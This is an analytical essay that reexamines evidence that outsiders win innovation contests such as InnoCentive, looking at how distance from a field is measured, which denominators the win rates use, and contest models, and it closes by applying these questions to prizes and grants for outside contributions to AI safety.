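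Fewer than a third of the 1,030 people approached took part. This limits how far the results apply to other roofers, carpenters and skaters, but it can't explain a difference between the same person's ideas for different products.

Outsiders' ideas were 0.19 standard deviations more novel than insiders' and 0.22 standard deviations less useful. Both differences were statistically significant but small. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, then in a random pair of one outsider's idea and one insider's, the outsider's would be more novel about 55% of the time and the insider's would be more useful about 56% of the time.

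For a contest, the best ideas matter more than the average, and outsiders compare better with insiders among the best ideas. Franke and colleagues estimated the gap at different points in the range of scores. The outsiders' advantage in novelty was close to zero at the 25th percentile, 0.28 at the 75th, and between 0.34 and 0.41 from the 85th upwards. Their disadvantage in usefulness was 0.41 at the median but less than 0.1 from the 85th percentile upwards, where it was no longer statistically significant. So the outsiders' most useful ideas were about as useful as the insiders', and their most novel ideas were clearly more novel. But these may not be the same ideas, because novelty and usefulness were only weakly correlated (0.20). A seeker whose own staff have already tried the obvious solutions needs an idea that is both novel and useful.

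Ideas also became more novel and less useful as the distance between markets grew. Roofers and carpenters are both craftsmen, while skating is a hobby, so the researchers treated any pairing with skaters as more distant. They point out that their skaters were also younger and more creative than the other participants, so the effect of distance may be partly due to these differences.

This result may not carry over fully to InnoCentive. The participants had five minutes, and experts judged their ideas without anyone having to make a working belt or mask. An InnoCentive seeker pays for a solution that meets its criteria and often wants experimental proof. Outsiders did worse on average on usefulness, which is closer than novelty to what InnoCentive's clients paid for. A fairer comparison would use problems that insiders had already failed to solve, because the distance reading predicts an advantage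 for outsiders mainly on those.

The experiment also avoided self-selection by participants, but the researchers still selected the markets. Franke and colleagues interviewed experts in various markets and picked three that shared a problem. Their outsiders therefore had relevant experience from the start, which an outsider picked at random may not have. If they had asked accountants about roofing belts, the ideas might have been just as novel but much less useful, or they might not.

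Franke and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the effect could be worth a lot of money. At the manufacturer 3M, projects that consulted "lead users" from related markets (people who experience a need earlier or more acutely than most) had average projected sales of $146 million, against $18 million for traditional projects. The researchers compare the effects of market and lead-user status in their own experiment, and on that basis attribute more than $40 million of the difference to the outside market, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They also note that 3M deliberately sought out markets more advanced than its own, so its outsiders were even less like a random sample than those in the experiment.

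Franke and colleagues offer two explanations for why outsiders' ideas were more novel. Outsiders may bring a solution that already exists in their own market, or they may think more freely because they don't know the usual solutions in the other market. The first explanation is close to the matching reading and the second to the distance reading. The researchers considered sorting the 639 ideas by origin, but found it very hard to tell whether an idea came from an existing solution, freer thinking or both. When they asked participants, most could not say where their ideas had come from.

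## What counts as outside the field

The outsider finding depends on one survey question, in which entrants rated the problem on a seven-point scale from 1 (inside their field) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). Jeppesen and Lakhani describe the answer as the distance between the entrant's field and the problem's field, but the question doesn't specify the problem's field. The crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem could reasonably have answered 1, because the solution used crystallography, or 7, because the firm had filed the problem under toxicology.

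### Where entrants placed themselves

The average answer was 2.88, with a standard deviation of 1.79. That is inside the boundary of the solvers' fields, which is 4 on the scale, but closer to the boundary than to 1. Lakhani writes in his thesis that the problems were on average at the boundary, which overstates the distance by more than a point.

The article doesn't report how many people gave each answer, but the average and standard deviation imply that at least 6% and at most 41% of the 320 respondents answered 5 or more. People who considered the problem outside their field were therefore a minority of the respondents. To derive the lower limit, call a person's answer *x*. The expression (*x* − 1)(*x* − 4) is zero or negative for answers up to 4 and rises to 18 at an answer of 7. Its average across the respondents is about 1.1, so at least 1.1/18, or 6%, must have answered 5 or more.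 For the upper limit, the expression (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) is never negative for a whole number and is at least 12 for answers of 5 or more. Its average is about 4.9, so at most 4.9/12, or 41%, can have answered 5 or more.

Of the three versions of the study, only the thesis compares the winners' answers with those of the other entrants. In it, Lakhani gives the winners' average as 3.35 and reports that a majority of each group placed the problem inside their field or at its boundary. So most winners were not outsiders by their own account.

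This seems to contradict the abstract of the 2006 working paper, where Lakhani and colleagues place the winners' problems at the boundary of their fields or outside them. Both statements can be true because both count the people who answered 4. Suppose that eight of the 40 winners answered 1, eight answered 2, twelve answered 4, ten answered 5 and two answered 6. The average is 3.35. The problem is then inside the field or at its boundary for 28 winners, at the boundary or outside for 24, and outside for only 12.

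The win rate can therefore rise with distance even when insiders win most of the prizes. The next example is also invented, but it has as many winners as the article reports, and its 320 answers can be arranged to match the published average and standard deviation.

| Invented example | Entrants | Winners | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside (1–3) | 210 | 21 | 10% |
| Boundary (4) | 50 | 7 | 14% |
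| Outside (5–7) | 60 | 11 | 18% |

In this distribution, outsiders are almost twice as likely to win as insiders but make up only 28% of the winners. Other distributions would also fit the published figures, so 28% is not an estimate of the real share.

### The raw correlations

The raw correlation between distance and winning is 0.088 (p is about 0.12), so distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in who won. If the answers about distance were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen winner would have placed the problem further from their own field than a randomly chosen loser did about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if distance made no difference.

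A small correlation could still come from a larger real effect. People answer a single question of this kind inconsistently, and random error in the answers usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

Answers about distance and about familiarity with similar problems had a correlation of −0.41, so they share only about a sixth of their variation. Some people must have often met similar problems that they still considered outside their field, as a chemist who has worked beside toxicologists for years might. Others must have found a problem new even though it was in their field. Familiarity had almost no correlation with winning (−0.05).

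A second way to identify outsiders is to check whether a person's listed interests match the problem's discipline. Such a match did not predict winning (the correlation was 0.006), so winners and losers differed by only about one percentage point in how often their interests matched.

The recorded match has an important advantage over the rating, because people listed their interests before they entered a contest and so before they knew whether they had won. But it is a crude measure, because someone can be interested in a discipline without being expert in it, and a person who ticks dozens of boxes will match nearly everything. The estimate's 95% confidence interval, about −0.10 to 0.12, is also wide enough to include an outsider advantage as large as the one in the ratings. So the match neither supports nor refutes the survey result.

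### Rating the distance after the contest

Winners knew they had won when they answered the survey, which could have affected their ratings in either direction. A winner may enjoy the thought that she beat the specialists, and so rate the problem as further from her field than she would have beforehand. Or she may feel that, since she solved it, it must have been within her expertise. Losers also have a motive to rate the problem as outside their field, because that would excuse their failure to solve it.

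Even a small bias could matter. If about half of the winners had raised their answer by one point after winning, that would account for the whole half-point gap between winners and losers. If they had lowered it by one point instead, the true gap would be about twice the reported one.

The wording of the two questions may have made this worse. The familiarity question asked people to think back to when they first saw the problem. The distance question mentioned no particular time, so someone who had spent weeks learning about a problem could answer based on the expertise she had since gained. Winners reported spending longer on their solutions, so this could have lowered their distance ratings more than the losers'. Some people were also answering years after the contest, and Lakhani notes that those who had submitted solutions in 2001 could not look up their submissions.

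Jeppesen and Lakhani discuss two possible objections to self-rating. People may be unable to judge the distance accurately, and members of high-status fields may see a greater distance than members of low-status ones. They reply that most solvers had doctorates and spent an average of 42.7 hours on their solutions, so their ratings were probably accurate.

This answers the first objection reasonably well, since someone who has worked on a problem for a week should know whether it resembles her usual work. It answers the second less well, because a doctorate and a week's work do not give people a common idea of how wide a field is. One organic chemist may count all of chemistry as her field and answer 1 for a polymer problem, while another with the same training counts only the reactions he works on and answers 5. If people with narrow specialties win more often, the survey could show an advantage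 for distance that is actually due to specialisation.

Entrants who listed more scientific interests tended to rate their problem as slightly further from their field. If the ratings reflected how narrowly entrants define their fields, we might expect the opposite, with narrow definers listing fewer interests and reporting greater distances. This is only weak evidence against that possibility, because the number of interests is a poor guide to how someone defines her own field.

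Jeppesen and Lakhani also argue that the answers required little subjective judgment, and that using two separate sources, the survey and InnoCentive's records, protects the study from bias. The records prevent people from claiming a win they did not have, but a real win could still influence how someone describes her expertise. InnoCentive could have avoided this problem by asking for the rating when each person submitted a solution.

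### Which field owns the problem

John Harrison was an outsider to astronomy but not to clockmaking, so whether he counts as an outsider depends on the choice of field. A navigator can find his longitude by comparing local time with the time at a place of known longitude, since the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour. The practical difficulty was building a clock that kept accurate time on a moving ship, a problem in Harrison's own field.

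Compared with the leading clockmakers, Harrison might instead belong near the boundary of the field. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that his design differed markedly from theirs and showed a new understanding of materials and mechanics. With the same knowledge, he could therefore count as a 7, a 1 or about a 4.

The 1714 act specified how accurate a method had to be, but experts' expectations made the problem seem to belong to astronomy. On InnoCentive, people also file a problem under a discipline before anyone has solved it, and they may well choose the field in which it arose. A specialist from the field that contains the answer can then win and appear to be an outsider.

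Harrison's story fits the matching reading at least as well as the distance reading, though it is often told as evidence for outsiders. A public prize attracted a man who already had the relevant skill. To support the distance reading, we would need evidence that his ignorance of astronomy helped him, or that he built a better clock because he was not one of the leading clockmakers. The second claim is more plausible, since his design departed from theirs.

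Sociologists were arguing about how to define an outsider long before InnoCentive existed. In 1983, Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh, who coined the phrase "focused naïveté", published a study of marginality and innovation among X-ray astronomers. Dean Simonton and Roger Handberg each published a short reply in the same journal the next year, and Gieryn and Hirsh responded. Simonton asked in his title whether the marginal effect was really all that marginal. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, the exchange was about how to measure marginality and how much it matters for solving scientific problems.

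X-ray astronomy is hard to classify because it was a new field. The atmosphere blocks X-rays from space, so the field could develop only once rockets could carry detectors above the atmosphere. Physicists who knew how to build such detectors did much of the early work. They were outsiders to traditional astronomy but insiders to the technique that made the discoveries possible. Nobody had been trained in X-ray astronomy, so it makes little sense to ask whether its first practitioners were outsiders to it.

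Researchers have also tried to identify marginal scientists by their institution, the prestige of their degree or their age, but Jeppesen and Lakhani report that these measures gave mixed results. They instead measure technical distance by entrants' own perception of it, citing Handberg. This avoids having to define how far apart all the sciences are, but it leaves each entrant to judge distance by her own standard.

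### Other ways to measure distance

Researchers can instead compare what scientists have written with the text of a problem. Ihl and colleagues did this with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each document as a mixture of those groups. A scientist's papers are close to a request for proposals if their mixtures are similar. Researchers can calculate this distance before anyone enters and use the same scale for everyone.

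The text measure relies on published papers, which may leave out a scientist's industrial work, failed projects and practical skills. Harrison would be hard to place at all with this measure. Two fields may also use different words for the same mathematics, as physicists and economists did with heat diffusion and option pricing, so the measured distance could be large even where a solution would transfer easily.

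The text measure captures something that affects behaviour, since scientists in Ihl and colleagues' experiment paid less attention to distant problems. But the experiment has no data on who won, so it can't show whether the outsider advantage still appears with a better measure of distance.

A study can also define distance by occupation or market, as the experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters did. A roofer then counts as an outsider to skating equipment however he rates his own expertise, and learning how his idea scored can't change that. Outsiders' ideas in the experiment were more novel but less useful on average, which supports only part of the distance reading.

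A study could also measure how much the solver differs from the seeker. But a polymer chemist who solves a food company's polymer problem differs greatly from the company and would still answer 1, inside my field, on the InnoCentive scale. Finding that people unlike the seeker produce better solutions would not show that outsiders to a problem's field do better than its specialists.

The word "periphery" can make a similar change in the meaning of distance easy to miss. In another study in his thesis, Lakhani examined PostgreSQL, a free database program that volunteers develop. He found that people outside the core team developed most of the features that added new functions, while core members worked on features that improved performance. "Outside" here describes a person's position in the project, and someone in that position may be a professional database programmer, so the result is weak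 evidence about people from distant fields. It is also a share of the features, and calculating a success rate would require knowing how many people tried.

Finally, researchers can measure how far an idea's source is from the problem, instead of how far its author is from the field. Lakhani cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who observed scientists in their laboratories and found that most of their analogies came from very similar fields or from fields within the same broad category. *Inspiration Source Distance and Design Ideation* (2014), a study of an online design platform, found that conceptually closer sources of inspiration seemed to help creativity more than distant ones across different design problems.

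These results count against a general claim that the most distant knowledge is the most useful. They do not directly contradict the InnoCentive result, because solvers can use ideas from closer to the problem, or further from it, than their own field. Lakhani suggests that successful solvers benefit from overlaps between neighbouring fields, and notes that crystallography and toxicology are both related to biology, which would make the crystallographer only a moderately distant outsider.

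### The same question in later contests

The most direct check is to ask the same question about different contests, as Acar and van den Ende (2016) did. They emailed 3,005 people who had entered InnoCentive's theoretical and experimental contests between December 2009 and May 2012, and 744 replied. Many of the replies were about contests that were still open, under evaluation or withdrawn, so the analysis used only the 230 people whose contest had a winner.

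According to their paper, the researchers used InnoCentive's archive to record whether one particular solution had won, so the survey answers and the outcome refer to the same contest. Pacific Standard instead described the outcome as a person's odds of winning across many contests.

Distance alone did not predict winning in this sample. The odds ratio was 0.99, where 1 means no relationship, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.29. The study therefore does not reproduce the average advantage that Jeppesen and Lakhani reported, although the interval includes both a modest advantage and a modest disadvantage.

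The earlier survey covered a winning entry from every winner, which could favour people who often entered distant contests, whereas Acar and van den Ende asked everyone about the last contest they had entered. This difference may help explain why the average advantage disappeared. But Acar and van den Ende also studied later contests and used different statistical models, so we can't tell whether the change in the question was responsible.

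The effect of distance did depend on how people searched for a solution. Acar and van den Ende's model estimated how distance was related to winning for each combination of hours spent and variety of knowledge used:

| | Narrow search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| Many hours | Greater distance went with better odds | Greater distance went with worse odds |
| Few hours | Little relationship | Little relationship |

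People far from the field who worked hard and searched narrowly had the best odds. Insiders and outsiders who spent few hours both had low odds, however they searched.

The pattern is a three-way interaction between distance, hours and variety, with an odds ratio of 0.48 (p = 0.008). The researchers had predicted it, which makes it more credible than a pattern they had only noticed in the data. But their regression covered only 218 people, and it estimated how the effect of distance changed with hours and variety at once. The two-way interactions of distance with hours and with variety were both weaker (p = 0.080 and p = 0.077). A handful of winners could change a result like this considerably, so it needs to be confirmed in another sample.

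In the later study, too, entrants described their expertise and their search after the firm had chosen a winner, and a winner may remember a messy search as a focused one. Distance ratings had a correlation of −0.40 with experience of similar problems, almost the same as the −0.41 between distance and familiarity in the earlier survey. This suggests that people in the two surveys understood the scale in much the same way, but it does not rule out a bias that both surveys share.

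Seven InnoCentive employees who worked with the client firms also told Acar and van den Ende that firms chose winners for novelty as well as feasibility. If so, outsiders should have had an advantage whenever their ideas were newer to the firm, yet distance made no detectable difference on average. Either outsiders' solutions were not consistently more novel, or they lost as much on feasibility as they gained on novelty.

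Evidence from another platform is also inconsistent. In *Radical and incremental solutions by marginal solvers in a broadcast search*, a master's thesis, Sluijter (2012) examined three contests on the Dutch website Battle of Concepts. He found a relationship between distance and the quality of proposals in only one of them, where it also depended on the entrants' level of education, so his conclusion that more distant solvers produce better solutions is stronger than his results allow. He also found that quality rose as proposals became more radical, up to a point, and then fell. But the other two contests did not confirm his results, and a panel from outside the firms judged how radical the proposals were, so this pattern may not describe what firms usually reward.

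## What the wins should be divided by

Even if researchers agreed on how to measure a person's distance from a problem, they would still have to choose what to divide the outsiders' wins by. InnoCentive's contests from 2001 to 2005 had a success rate of 0.07% per registered solver and 29.5% per posted problem. Both figures are correct, though the second is about 400 times the first.

### Five rates from the same contests

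| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered solvers | 59 / 80,000 | 0.07% | How many of the people on the site ever won? |
| People who opened a statement | 59 / 14,659 | 0.4% | How often does someone who reads a problem in full go on to win a contest? |
| Entrants | 59 / 993 | 5.9% | How often does someone who submits at least once win at least once? |
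| Entries | 75 / about 1,640 | 4.6% | How often does a single submission win? |
| Problems posted | 49 / 166 | 29.5% | How often does a firm that posts a problem pay for a solution? |

The rate per registered solver is the least informative, because many solvers joined late in the period and most never opened a problem statement. Unlike the rate per entry, all three rates that count people also depend on how long the study lasted, because someone who keeps entering contests has more chances to win at least once.

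The number of winners is slightly uncertain. Jeppesen and Lakhani count 59, but they also report that 87.5% of winners won once, 8% won twice, one contract laboratory won three times and another won four. A count of 64 winners would fit these shares and the 75 awards better, and would raise the rate per entrant to 6.4%.

The rate per problem is much higher than the rate per entry because problems received about ten entries each on average. If each entry had an independent 4.6% chance of winning, at least one of the ten would win 37% of the time. The actual solve rate was lower, partly because the entries were spread unevenly and some problems had several winners.

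An entrant's chance of winning also depended heavily on the choice of contest. Solved problems received an average of 16.8 entries and unsolved ones 7.0, but there were more unsolved problems, so each group received about 820 entries in total. About 9% of the entries to solved problems won, and none of the entries to unsolved problems did.

### Hours per winning entry

None of these rates accounts for how much work people did. The survey's average of 42.7 hours per entry, multiplied by 1,640 entries, gives about 70,000 hours, or 930 for each winning entry. This estimate is probably too high, because winners worked longer than other entrants and were twice as likely to answer the survey.

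A better estimate uses separate averages for winners and everyone else. Jeppesen and Lakhani's averages, 111.75 hours for winners and 33.49 for the rest, give a total of about 61,000 hours, or 810 per winning entry. The averages that Lakhani and colleagues published earlier, 74.1 and 35.7 hours, give 820 per winning entry. The two analyses differ on how long winners worked, but this hardly affects the result because losing entries took up roughly nine-tenths of the hours.

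So entrants put in around 800 hours of work for each winning entry, or about 20 weeks for one person working full time. This is a very rough estimate. The survey's average has a 95% confidence interval of about 30 to 56 hours, which alone would put the simple estimate between 650 and 1,220 hours. Entrants also gave their hours from memory, and for only one entry each.

Two other gaps probably make the estimate too low. The survey under-represents contests that required experimental proof, where an entry is likely to take longer. About a tenth of respondents worked in teams, and the question was how much time "you" had needed, so some may have left out their teammates' hours.

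The estimate also excludes the time spent by people who read a problem but submitted nothing. There were about 38,000 such readings. They would add about 130 hours per winning entry if each took 15 minutes, or about 510 if each took an hour.

Dividing wins by hours worked would barely change the comparison between outsiders and insiders who entered, since the survey found almost no relationship between distance and hours worked. It could matter more if outsiders read many problems before finding one they could attempt, but nobody recorded the time spent reading.

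### Women, from opening a statement to winning

Women are the only group in the study we can count at every stage from opening a statement to winning. Jeppesen and Lakhani used software to infer gender from names, and its results differed from the survey's in only 2.6% of cases. It classified 12,786 of the people who had opened a statement. We calculated the first row of the table by multiplying that total by the published share of women, 15.6%.

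| | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a statement | about 1,995 | about 10,790 | |
| Submitted a solution | 113 | 880 | |
| Won | 9 | 50 | |
| Entrants per person who opened a statement | 5.7% | 8.2% | 0.69 |
| Winners per entrant | 8.0% | 5.7% | 1.40 |
| Winners per person who opened a statement | 0.45% | 0.46% | 0.97 |

The last ratio is the product of the two above it, which almost exactly cancel out.

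The difference per entrant could easily be due to chance. If women and men had won at the same rate, about 6.7 of the winners would have been women, and there were nine. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.33, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's win rate to men's runs from 0.7 to 2.8. The interval is almost as wide per person who opened a statement, from 0.5 to 2.0, so the counts don't establish that women and men did equally well by that measure.

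These counts are much weaker evidence of an advantage than the abstract suggests, where Jeppesen and Lakhani write that women "performed significantly better than men". That claim is based on the regression, which covers only survey respondents, among whom women had won almost twice as often as men. The regression also adjusts for hours and familiarity, which a simple count can't do. But the counts include every entrant and every winner, so they aren't affected by who skipped the questionnaire.

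The first row leaves out 1,873 people who had opened a statement but whom the software could not classify, mostly because they had given only initials. If the share of women among them was the same as among the people it did classify, the comparison between women and men does not change. If half of them were women, women who opened a statement won only about 72% as often as men who did.

### Why there is no such table for outsiders

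The distance ratings come from the survey, so they are missing for the thousands of people who opened a problem statement but submitted nothing, for two-thirds of the entrants, and for about a third of the winners. The closest substitute is whether a person had listed the problem's discipline as an interest.

| Share of each group | Women | People who had not listed the discipline | People who rated the problem outside their field |
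|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a statement | 15.6% | 63% | unknown |
| Submitted a solution | 11.4% | 56% | unknown |
| Gave usable survey answers | 10% | 53% | between 6% and 41% |
| Won | 15.2% | about 53% of the winners surveyed | not published |

Among people who opened a statement, those who had not listed the discipline entered about three-quarters as often as those who had. Survey respondents in the two groups won at almost the same rate. If the win rates were also similar among the other entrants, people who opened a statement without having listed the discipline won about three-quarters as often as those who had listed it.

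We can infer little from this about outsiders as the survey defined them, because the interest match was only weakly related to the distance ratings. If the last column were complete, the outsiders' win rate per person who opened a statement could be higher or lower than the insiders'.

### The best entry and the average one

A contest rewards the best entry, so a group's wins may be a poor guide to how good its entries usually are. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, contrast such a contest with one among a company's sales staff. The company earns money from every salesperson, so it wants good results from all of them. Its research department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones, since it can use the outstanding idea and discard the rest.

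Suppose entry quality is normally distributed in each group. Insiders' entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outsiders' entries are worse on average, with a mean of −0.5, but more varied, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The firm pays for any entry above a fixed standard.

| Standard an entry must exceed | Insiders' entries that succeed | Outsiders' entries that succeed |
|---|---|---|
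| 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.0% |

Insiders do better when the standard is below 1, and outsiders do better when it is above 1. At a standard of 3, an outsider's entry is about seven times as likely to succeed, even though the average outsider's entry is worse. In general, if the outsiders' mean is *d* insider standard deviations lower and their standard deviation is *s* times the insiders', with *s* above 1, the groups are equally likely to succeed when the standard is *d*/(*s* − 1) insider standard deviations above the insiders' mean.

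Outsiders can have more successful entries than insiders simply because more outsiders enter, even if their entries don't have a wider spread. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1, outsiders' mean is still −0.5, and the firm's standard is 2. An insider's entry then has a 2.3% chance of success and an outsider's a 0.6% chance. If 100 insiders and 1,000 outsiders enter, we should expect about 2.3 successes from insiders and 6.2 from outsiders. Outsiders then supply 73% of the successes, although an outsider's entry is only about a quarter as likely to succeed as an insider's.

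A list of winners could look the same whether outsiders win because their results vary more and the standard is high, or only because more of them enter. An outsider thinking of entering has a better chance than an insider in the first case, but a worse one in the second.

Jeppesen and Lakhani favour the explanation based on spread, writing that broadcast search uses the high variance among marginal people and takes the best match. But InnoCentive's records show only which entries won, so nobody can estimate the mean or spread of quality in either group. In the experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters, outsiders' ideas compared best with insiders' near the top of the quality range. That fits a wider spread among outsiders, at least for ideas produced in five minutes.

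### What a larger crowd does

More entrants give a firm more chances of an outstanding entry, but each entrant then has a smaller chance of the prize and less reason to work hard. Earlier economic models emphasised the second effect, and in some of them the best number of competitors was two. Terwiesch and Xu combine the two effects in one model.

In their model, the quality of a solution depends on the entrant's expertise, effort and luck. One version covers open-ended requests for ideas, where all entrants are equally expert and luck determines how well an idea fits the firm's taste. Each of *n* entrants then puts in an effort of

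*e* = *θ*²(*n* − 1) / (*μcn*²),

where *θ* is the return on effort, *c* is its cost and *μ* measures the spread of luck. An effort of *e* adds *θ* ln *e* to the quality of a solution. The best of *n* entries is better than the average one by *μ* ln *n*, the usual result for the distribution they assume.

If the number of entrants rises from 10 to 20, each one's effort falls by 47%, which lowers the quality of every entry by 0.64*θ*. But having more entries raises the expected quality of the best one by 0.69*μ*. People can expect to cover their costs in a large contest only if *μ* is at least about as large as *θ*, and then the firm gains from the larger crowd. But each person's chance of winning falls from 10% to 5%.

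Terwiesch and Xu prove that a firm interested only in the best entry should let everyone enter, both for this kind of project and for projects that people solve by trial and error. When expertise determines the result, letting everyone enter is best if expertise varies enough relative to the return on effort. A firm interested only in the average entry should limit the number of entrants in all three cases. These results assume a simplified contest in which a single number measures quality and everyone knows how many people are competing.

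*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses data from real programming contests on TopCoder. The platform divides competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20, gives the rooms in a division the same three problems and 75 minutes, and scores their code automatically. Some people who sign up don't show up, so rooms working on the same problem differ in size. The researchers could therefore compare larger and smaller rooms on the same problem, adjusting for competitors' skill ratings.

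The data cover 645 problems from 2001 to 2007, with 9,661 room-problem combinations. Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about five points, from a typical average of 283. The top score fell by only 0.88 points, with a standard error of 1.52, so the data are consistent with no change.

The result depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems came from a single area of programming, such as geometry or sorting, and usually had a standard approach. On these, each extra competitor lowered the top score by about 5.5 points. On problems that combined several areas, each extra competitor raised the top score by about 2.2 points, although the average score still fell. A larger crowd thus seems to help most when nobody knows in advance which approach will work. This is probably true of many problems that a firm's own scientists have failed to solve.

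The study is a limited guide to InnoCentive. Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so it can't show what happens when a crowd grows from 10 to 100. TopCoder's competitors could see their rivals' ratings and who had already submitted. InnoCentive's entrants did not know how many rivals they had, so a larger crowd may have discouraged them less. All the TopCoder competitors were programmers, and Boudreau and colleagues did not measure anyone's distance from a field. Their results support opening a contest to more people when the right approach is uncertain, but those people need not be outsiders.

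The choice of denominator can also greatly change the success rate within a single contest. In one TopCoder contest, 338 people opened a problem about basketball strategy that combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of these, 66 submitted a solution, and 47 solutions passed the tests. The success rate was 71% per submission and 14% per person who opened the problem.

### The missing specialists

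None of the denominators shows whether the contests did better than another way of working on the same problems. Lakhani and colleagues write in their 2006 working paper that they do not yet have an empirical basis for comparing their result with traditional problem solving in academic or commercial laboratories. They add that many of the firms' laboratories had failed to solve these problems, which they think makes the contests' success noteworthy.

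The firms' failures are a poor baseline. Their success rate was zero on the problems they had already failed to solve, so a second attempt by anyone could only match or improve on it. A new team of chemists might also have solved 30% of those problems.

The missing comparison is with specialists in the problem's field who work outside the firm and receive the same problem statement, deadline and prize. A fair comparison would also give them about as much working time as the entrants, who spent an estimated 61,000 hours on 166 problems, or roughly 370 hours per problem. Ten specialists working separately for 37 hours each would match both that time and the typical number of entries, and would probably try more approaches than one specialist working for 370 hours.

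Even then, the specialists would be working on assigned problems, whereas InnoCentive's entrants chose their own. InnoCentive could have dealt with this by announcing some problems, chosen at random, only to solvers in the relevant discipline and the rest to everyone. If both sets had the same solve rate, people from other fields would have added little to the contests' success. If the open contests did better, the advantage could come from having more entrants or more varied ones, so the researchers would also have to compare contests with similar numbers of entries.

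Of the published cases, the toxicology problem comes closest to such a comparison, because outside toxicologists had tried it before the crystallographer did. But Jeppesen and Lakhani chose this case as an illustration, and they do not report how long the toxicologists worked or what the firm offered them.

Terwiesch and Xu compare a contest with the firm's own research, but only in theory. When expertise matters most, a large enough crowd can beat the firm because it may include someone far more expert than the firm's staff. For trial-and-error projects, a contest is worthwhile only if outsiders can run experiments more cheaply, because the firm could run the same experiments itself.

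### Whose decision the rate should inform

A firm deciding whether to post a problem should begin with the solve rate for problems like its own, since solve rates varied widely between disciplines. The number of people who fail matters little to the firm, except that it has to judge their entries, which came to about 33 for every problem solved. It also has to pay InnoCentive's fee and spend staff time whether or not it accepts a solution. To choose between a contest and a contractor, it would need the contractor's success rate on the same kind of problem, which the studies don't provide.

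The right denominator for an outsider deciding whether to try depends on how far she has got. If she has a solution ready to submit, the closest guide is the win rate per entry among similar outsiders. If she is deciding whether to start reading problem statements, she needs the win rate per outsider who opens one. The rate for everyone who opens one is 0.4%, but nobody knows the rate for outsiders alone.

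She may also want to know how much she is likely to earn for her time. The published averages imply that a typical entrant competes for a prize of about $22,000. At a 4.6% chance of winning, an entry is worth roughly $1,000, or about $25 per hour of work. The true figure could easily be lower, because easier problems tended to have smaller prizes and the estimate leaves out laboratory costs and the time she spends reading problems she does not enter. Her own prospects could be far better or worse than average, so whether she has a good answer should matter more to her than the win rate per registered solver or per entrant.

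A funder that pays researchers in advance has to divide the wins by everyone it pays, including those who fail. At 800 hours per winning entry and an assumed $50 an hour, each success would cost $40,000, compared with an average prize of $29,689. Firms that run contests can pay less because they don't pay unsuccessful entrants.

To choose between outsiders and insiders, the funder needs to know how many successes per dollar each group would produce if the funder selected the people itself. The InnoCentive survey doesn't measure this, because its outsiders selected themselves after reading a particular problem. The rate per entrant would be a somewhat better guide if the funder first asked applicants to propose a solution to a specific problem, because applicants without an idea could drop out before the funder paid them.

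## Citing the figures for outside contributions to AI safety

AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, and alignment is the part of it concerned with making a system do what people intend. Several people who work on these problems want researchers from other fields to join them. They usually support this by pointing to other contests or to what a particular field could offer, rather than by citing the InnoCentive studies. Their examples raise the same questions about who entered and who failed.

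### The case for asking other fields

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, writes in its call for grant applications, *The Alignment Project*, that a solution to AI alignment will need "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before". The first grants, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, include one for the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who will apply mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems.

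This fits the matching reading better than the distance reading. The Institute assessed each proposal on criteria that included relevance and feasibility, and it chose economists because it judged that an existing branch of economics suited the problem, not because they knew little about alignment.

*United We Align*, a research agenda by a computational psychologist, cites FoldIt, a computer game in which players fold proteins. Players solved problems that had eluded specialists for years, and the psychologist hopes that well-organised groups could speed up alignment research too. But FoldIt rewards every player by the same rules, and the players' small contributions add up to a solution. The psychologist accepts that the method needs a problem that can be divided this way, with shared rules for rewarding contributions. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to score contributions. The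 agenda also doesn't say how many FoldIt players found nothing.

OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, argues more selectively that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner and the judges can easily verify a solution. The historical example is the autonomous vehicle challenges that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used to bring varied people into the field. OscarD thinks prizes would suit devices for checking what a data centre's computers are doing, but doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a prize.

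In 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours assessing the idea of an alignment prize of tens of millions of dollars or more. The researcher was "mildly excited" and thought a prize might attract brilliant people with fresh perspectives, but was sceptical that outsiders would do good work on questions phrased in the field's arcane language. The researcher used the longitude prize that Harrison won as a model because it had a clear test of success. A colleague, Marie Buhl, commented that the prize would have much effect only if a large proportion of the entrants were new to alignment. Otherwise it would mostly move existing researchers from one problem to another.

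### Do newcomers bring new ideas?

The distance reading assumes that a field's specialists think alike and that outsiders bring different ideas. johnswentworth (2022), who has trained newcomers to alignment, reports nearly the opposite in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*: the newcomers tend to start with similar ideas. He is replying to people who want to fund almost everyone who wishes to try. Funders who do this can accept that most projects will fail, but they need the projects to differ from one another, and he thinks the projects are too similar. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI.

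Suppose 100 newcomers have 100 different ideas, each with an independent 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 63%. If 75 of them instead share a single idea and the other 25 each have their own, there are only 26 ideas and the chance falls to 23%, though the funder still pays for 100 people.

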